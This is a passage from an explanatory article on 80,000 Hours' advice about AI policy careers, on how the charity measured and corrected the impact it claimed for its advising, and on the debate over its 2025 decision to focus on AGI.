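Horizon also runs a part-time online programme for people changing career. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertised it to mid-career professionals, graduate students and professors.

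The fifth fellowship placed science and engineering graduates with policymakers in the Defense Department and Congress. It was in its second year when the National Security Innovation Network invited applications in *April 15 Deadline to Apply For NSIN Technology and National Security Fellowship* (2021). The fellowship may have ended, since the network's website now redirects to the Defense Innovation Unit.

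Bravender (2025) reported in *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze* that the Wilson Center, one of the recommended think tanks, had cut staff and cancelled events after a presidential order reduced it to the minimum the law requires.

### Elite degrees and short timelines

According to the article, attending a famous university helps because people in Washington often have to judge strangers quickly and rely on conventional credentials to do it. 80,000 Hours had earlier estimated that a Harvard or Yale law graduate who ran for Congress had between a 1 in 8 and a 1 in 12 chance of winning a seat, compared with perhaps 1 in 40 for a congressional staffer.

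These figures show who succeeds, but not how much the degree helps. Yale Law School selects people who are already ambitious and often well connected, and many of them would have done well without it. An applicant who borrows heavily to attend can therefore expect a smaller benefit than the comparison suggests. The value of the credential also varies with the president. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, 41 per cent of mid-level and senior White House staff under Biden had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21 per cent in Trump's first term.

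Time is a bigger problem if AGI may arrive soon. A law degree takes three years, so someone who starts in autumn 2027 will finish in 2030. For people who expect the crucial decisions soon, the 2025 guide recommends shorter or part-time master's programmes over law degrees and doctorates, and suggests fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress. Many congressional jobs require only a bachelor's degree. The guide still advises building contacts and expertise before an issue becomes urgent, as biosecurity specialists had done before officials turned to them when Covid-19 arrived.

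80,000 Hours had already corrected its advice on preparation once, in its 2017 review. Its career guide had encouraged young people to build career capital, and some readers concluded that they should go into consulting, software engineering or technology start-ups. 80,000 Hours said that these were rarely the best early choices for someone focused on its top problems, and admitted that it had encouraged the mistake by putting consulting and start-ups at the top of a ranking. It distinguished flexible career capital, which is useful in many careers, from narrow career capital, which is useful in only a few. The narrow kind, it said, was usually worth more to someone who had already chosen a problem. People could often build it in jobs that did good immediately, and work done sooner was more valuable, so 80,000 Hours advised most readers to enter a priority path directly or perhaps go to graduate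 school.

The 2025 guide seems to reverse this when it tells beginners to avoid "tunnel vision" on AI jobs and build broad career capital, but the skills and contacts it describes are broad only within policy. They are fairly narrow by the 2017 definition, since knowing how a Senate office works is of little use to a consultant or a software engineer. The guide also acknowledges that an intern in Congress will probably spend much of the time answering phones. The two pieces of advice agree that someone set on AI policy should start in policy, but differ on whether the first job has to involve AI. The case for a first job that does is stronger the less time a person thinks is left.

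### An invented example

Suppose it is December 2026 and Ana is a 23-year-old American with a computer science degree from a state university. Her professors think she could get into a good doctoral programme but not a top-10 one, and no AI company has offered her a job. She spent a summer in her state legislature and enjoyed it. She thinks AGI is likely within five years.

The first two rules don't apply to her, and the third favours working in government. Given her expectations about AGI, the 2025 guide favours a job in Congress over law school. She could look for a junior post with a lawmaker who is active on AI, then apply to TechCongress in summer 2027 if she meets its requirements. She could do a part-time master's later.

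Several facts would change this. If she had a place at a top-10 department, that would be a reason to try safety research first. If Anthropic's policy team offered her a job, the advice in the 2023 article would be to take it, subject to the objections about working at AI companies. If she were Canadian, a think tank or the Canadian government would be more realistic. If she expected AGI in twenty years instead of five, a master's or law degree from a leading school would look much better.

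Ana's politics also matter, because congressional jobs are nearly always partisan, and the 2026 review warns that even a donation can tie a person to one party for many roles. If she had disliked her summer in the legislature, research would probably suit her better, whatever her grades. For someone who can't move to Washington, the review suggests state government, which it describes as faster and less competitive, though Congress may override state AI laws.

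### Avoiding harm

Anyone with enough influence to improve a policy can also make it worse. In its 2023 article, 80,000 Hours lists honesty and thoughtfulness among the most reliable protections against this, and says that any scheming can do damage. It says people in government should act from a real wish to improve the long-run future, not out of loyalty to a group. It adds that an official known to belong to a small community such as effective altruism can damage that community's reputation and make it harder for other members to work with government. The warning is fair, though it partly protects the charity's own movement. The danger of speeding up a race between AI developers matters more for everyone else.

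In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours also warns that officials may tie AI safety to one political camp, reassure the public when nobody has dealt with the risks, or hold back technology that would have been extremely beneficial. Officials who worry most about false reassurance will tend to favour restrictions, which those who worry about lost benefits will tend to oppose. Mistakes also last longer in government, where reversing a law is much harder than correcting a think tank's report.

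The review advises people to avoid options that might do great harm, to get training and learn from experienced colleagues, and to take on only work that matches their abilities. It also says 80,000 Hours has not recommended many jobs in the Defense Department because of the potential for harm there. The 2023 article had listed several of the department's offices among those likely to matter most for AI policy. Work in an influential office can also do harm, but avoiding such offices leaves their decisions to other people.

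## What the advising achieved and how it changed under him

80,000 Hours used to judge its advising mainly by the plan changes people reported. By 2018, staff rated each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, with each rating representing roughly ten times the expected added impact of the one below it.

Staff at 80,000 Hours might give a switch to a different graduate programme a rating of 1. They usually gave 10 or more to a successful move into a priority path if the charity had played an important part in it. They gave 100 for a larger shift into a more senior position, and by the end of 2018 they had given 1,000 only once.

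The rating depended on how likely the person was to make the change without help, and on how much more good the new career would do. For example, if a move into AI policy would add 100 points of impact but the person had a 70 per cent chance of making it anyway, the charity could claim 30 points. Nobody can observe either number, so staff had to guess both, often before the new career had begun. In its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours estimated that only 40 per cent of the people whose changes it rated 10 that year had started to have an impact. Another 30 per cent were still building career capital, and the rest had changed their plans but not yet reached a milestone such as a graduate school place.

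### What the advising cost in September 2017

The charity published its fullest figures for September 2017, the month before Bowerman arrived, when it received 225 applications and advised 41 people. Going by recent results, staff expected a tenth of the 41 to make a rated-10 change within six months. They guessed that this would rise to a fifth within 18 months. The charity's costs that month were about $65,000, so:

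41 × 0.20 ≈ 8 rated-10 changes

$65,000 ÷ 8 ≈ $8,100 for each change

80,000 Hours thought $8,100 was too high, because more people would change career after the 18 months and because much of the money was an investment in later years. The $65,000 also seems to cover the whole charity, since it spent about $767,000 in 2017, or $64,000 a month. But the $8,100 leaves out the good that staff could have done in other jobs, and it depends heavily on the guess that a fifth of the advisees would make a large change. If only a tenth ever did, each change cost about $16,000.

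### The 2018 results

Changes rated 10 fell from 50 in 2017 to 38 in 2018, while changes rated 100 rose from 2 to 10. In the 2018 review, Todd, then the charity's chief executive, gave several possible reasons for the fall. Staff had probably applied a stricter standard, which might have led them to undercount by about 20 per cent. They might also have spent up to a fifth fewer hours on advising. A more worrying possibility was that the advice had become less effective, but he thought the data were too noisy to tell.

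On the charity's scale, the rise matters more than the fall. Ten rated-100 changes are worth 1,000 points and 38 rated-10 changes 380, so the year's result depended largely on judgements about ten people. Todd thought that about half of the ten owed a lot to content and advice like the charity's existing programmes, rather than to personal contact with its founders.

About 80 per cent of the people advised in 2018 said they would recommend the service. That is good evidence that they liked it, but it shows little about what they did afterwards.

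These results are for the whole programme, and the charity did not publish results for each adviser. Bowerman was one of only two advisers by the end of the year, so he presumably advised some of the 217 people. Staff counted a change in the year they heard about it, so part of the 2018 total must have come from advice given before he joined.

### Who deserves the credit

In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), contacted people behind some of the top plan changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review, according to the charity's *Our mistakes*. She asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some described a significantly smaller role for it than the review had. She estimated that the review had overstated the charity's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. When staff looked again, five changes rated 100 or more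 failed their new standard; the charity had recorded 21 changes at that level by the end of 2018.

Part of the difficulty is that other people usually help with a career change too. Often the charity only speeds up a move that would have happened anyway, and it had not properly allowed for what the person would have learned in the meantime. For example, a lawyer who moves into AI policy two years early gives up two years of legal experience.

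Halving the impact makes a large difference to whether the work was worth doing. Todd had estimated that 100 points took $45,000 and 0.45 of a staff year, averaged over the charity's history. (His totals of $3.2 million and 6,000 points give about $53,000.) He thought a typical rated-100 change added at least a year of work about as useful as that of the charity's own staff, more than double the staff time it took. If the true impact was half as large, the same benefit took 0.9 of a staff year, and most of the margin disappears. The advising still looks cheap if such a change is worth $1 million to $3 million, as donors and researchers typically say, but Todd acknowledged significant reasons why their answers might be too high.

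80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. It dropped the points and began to investigate its largest claimed successes in more depth.

Advice can also do harm. The charity admits that before 2019 an unnamed adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The advisee published work that they later regretted because it might help somebody develop dangerous technology. Staff began recording negative plan changes in 2018 and found four that year, all small, though they are much less likely to hear about such cases than about successes.

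### Calls since 2020

The advising grew quickly after 2020, as figures from 80,000 Hours show. The fourth column divides calls by applications.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Average usefulness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
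| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

Calls nearly tripled in 2021, while Bowerman was running the one-on-one programme, and this is the result most reasonably connected with him. Colleagues and a growing audience also helped. The average rating did not fall, so the expansion doesn't seem to have made the calls worse.

Since he became chief executive, the number of calls has fallen a little and getting one has become much harder. Advisers raised their bar for accepting applicants, which 80,000 Hours estimated cut calls by about a fifth. They also started approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, instead of waiting for them to apply. In 2023, 80,000 Hours had already shifted some effort from raising the number of calls to outreach and headhunting.

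It is hard to say whether this more selective service achieves more than the old one. For advising, the charity's review of 2023 to mid-2025 reports applications, calls and ratings. These can't be compared with the plan changes of 2018, since a satisfied advisee may never change career. The charity also warned that the review was more positive than it would otherwise have been, partly because problems are harder to write about briefly. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 34 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on their ability to do good, but that figure covers the website and podcast as well as the calls, and the survey reached only people who had stayed in the movement.

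### Headhunting and staff

The charity initially had hopes for headhunting but paused the service in January 2021, partly because early data suggested that it was less cost-effective than advising. Headhunting later looked more promising as staff got to know more candidates and AI safety organisations created more jobs. Staff also came to think that transformative AI might arrive soon, which favoured headhunting because a search can fill a post within months, while advice to a student may take years to have any effect.

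Between the restart in 2023 and mid-2025, headhunters ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which their work had made some difference. That is about one for every 20 searches, though some placements would have become known later. The evidence is fairly good for 15 of them, because the employer hired someone who had not applied and whom it was not otherwise considering. Language models cut the staff time for a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes.

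In its half-year update of March 2026, 80,000 Hours said it was moving effort from fully automated searches to human searches with AI assistance, because a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. It counted 647 "strong new leads", meaning people whom a hiring manager contacted and had not known about before. It did not say in the update how many of them got jobs.

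By then the charity had 50 staff, up from about 34 full-time equivalents in 2023. Twelve worked in career services, only four of them as advisers. The advisers aimed to hold about 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about 1,200 a year. A trial version of a chatbot called AdvisorBot helped people prepare for calls and look for jobs. The charity had also signed up one more adviser, and in May it advertised for others, calling staff capacity one of its biggest bottlenecks. As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* listed nothing newer than the March update, so 80,000 Hours had not yet published results for that year's calls.

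In April 2025 the charity also left its parent organisation, Effective Ventures, and became two linked bodies, a registered charity and a non-profit company that runs the programmes. In a forum discussion of the review summary from 80,000 Hours (2025), a staff member explained that British regulators may not regard advice to someone considering a job at a for-profit company as clearly charitable. This is relevant to 80,000 Hours because it has often recommended jobs at AI companies.

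### The 2025 decision to focus on AGI

Bowerman announced his largest change as chief executive on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. The charity would now focus its proactive effort on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It would keep its older material online but generally write nothing new on unrelated subjects. The post was written on behalf of the organisation, though *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours* (80,000 Hours, May 2026) makes the chief executive ultimately responsible for starting and closing programmes.

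80,000 Hours (2025) argued that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also argued that governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people who entered the field soon could still influence them, and that the charity was well placed to help them do so. To support the 2030 date, it cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, an analysis by the research group Epoch of what might limit the growth of AI systems, the opinions of people inside AI companies, and a report on short timelines from Convergence Analysis.

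The charity has since moved the date back. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to AGI by 2030 until January 2026, and now refers to the next decade, according to a note on the page. Staff still consider 2030 plausible, but they think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and give each period less than a 50% chance. The May 2026 strategy says "likely by 2040", with a footnote that this is deliberately conservative to keep the page from going out of date. A few extra years only slightly weaken the case for hurrying, since someone who starts a degree in 2027 could still be early in their career in 2035.

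The decision changed the advising less than it changed the podcast, where Bowerman expected the share of episodes about AI to rise from about 40 to about 80 per cent. He wrote that advisers would speak to much the same people as before, because they had for years chosen people partly for their interest in the charity's top problems, especially AI. They would still talk to someone who wanted to work on animal welfare, for instance, but would set a higher bar for applicants not mainly interested in AI. Headhunting had concentrated on AI because the team was small, and would continue to do so.

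During Bowerman's years as AI policy specialist, many readers thought the charity cared about little except AI. In an informal poll in early 2020, engaged members of the movement thought it valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times as highly as its staff actually did. The charity then began to give other problems more prominence, but five years later it narrowed its focus to AI.

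### Objections and Bowerman's replies

Forum commenters on 80,000 Hours (2025) both praised and criticised the decision. Many critics accepted that AI was important but worried about losing a broad introduction to effective altruism. One commenter, Rockwell, wanted the charity to launch its AI work under another name, because newer groups could not quickly replace a trusted site built over thirteen years. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run a student group at the University of Chicago, expected the group to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice.

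Bowerman replied that the charity's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. Nick Laing, another critic, answered that it plays an enormous role in bringing people in, whatever its purpose. The charity's own figures support Laing. In the 2024 survey, 59 per cent of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved.

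Losing that audience could also hurt the work on AI. Romain Barbe wrote that he had found the site while looking for general advice on doing good, and would have skipped one about AI. He gave more to AI than to any other cause in 2024, and managed the French translation of the charity's guide. Bowerman replied that the general career guide would remain a central part of the site. Arden Koehler, who ran the website, admitted that the change might shrink the audience, but hoped that urgency would attract new people, including older ones. The charity has not published figures that would show who was right. Neel Nanda made a good point in favour of the change: if the charity's advice leads mostly towards AI, readers are better off knowing that than thinking it is neutral.

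Laing also thought the bet was too large, and that the charity could keep AI as its top priority without giving up nearly everything else. Bowerman said that every option involved a bet, and that it was harmful if visitors did not quickly see how urgent the charity considered AI. He added that he might be wrong, and apologised for the hurt the post had caused, since he had come to effective altruism through global health himself.

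Covering many causes is also a bet, but it is easier to reverse. Another reader therefore asked the charity to commit in advance to broadening its work again if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. 80,000 Hours had promised in its announcement to identify signs that the plan was failing. In its May 2026 strategy, it says it would change course if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but it sets no such threshold.

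David Mathers made the most technical objection, which was about the criteria for AGI in a Metaculus question. To qualify, a system had to pass some tests of coding and general knowledge, assemble a complicated model car, and imitate a person. It did not have to carry out a task lasting days or weeks, or learn new tasks as fast as people do. Mathers argued that a system could therefore meet the criteria and still be unable to replace most office workers.

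Bowerman agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" for AGI and said he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved. According to his colleague Cody Fenwick, the forecast was for about 2057 in March 2022 and for 2030 three years later. Such a large shift suggests that AI had progressed faster than forecasters expected, even if the question does not measure AGI well. The forecast is much weaker evidence for the date itself, which is what the announcement had used it for. It could be too early or too late for AGI, because the question also requires robotic skills that Bowerman's preferred definition leaves out. He thought AI might matter strategically even before it met that definition, for example by automating AI research.

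### More time and the case for a pause

Greg Colbourn asked whether a safe transition to AGI was possible, and wanted much more effort to go into slowing or stopping AGI development. In what he called a brief sketch of his personal view, Bowerman agreed that more time to solve the problems would be really useful, all else equal. But he doubted that anyone could bring about a really effective pause, and was relatively more enthusiastic about other ways of reducing the risk. He also guessed that he put the chance of catastrophe lower than Colbourn did.

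He said he did not have time to discuss the arguments for and against, so he did not explain there why he doubted a pause. Koehler gave her reasons in reply to a similar comment from Geoffrey Miller. She was pessimistic about persuading the whole world to stop developing such a commercially attractive technology. She thought a pause would probably help if everyone observed it, and said working out how to enforce one would fit the charity's new focus.

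Miller had also accused 80,000 Hours of doing a lot of harm by encouraging talented young people to join AI companies, where in his view they had made the companies look responsible without slowing them down. Koehler did not address this in the reply. The announcement lists AI companies as an example of a place where someone can accidentally do a lot of harm.
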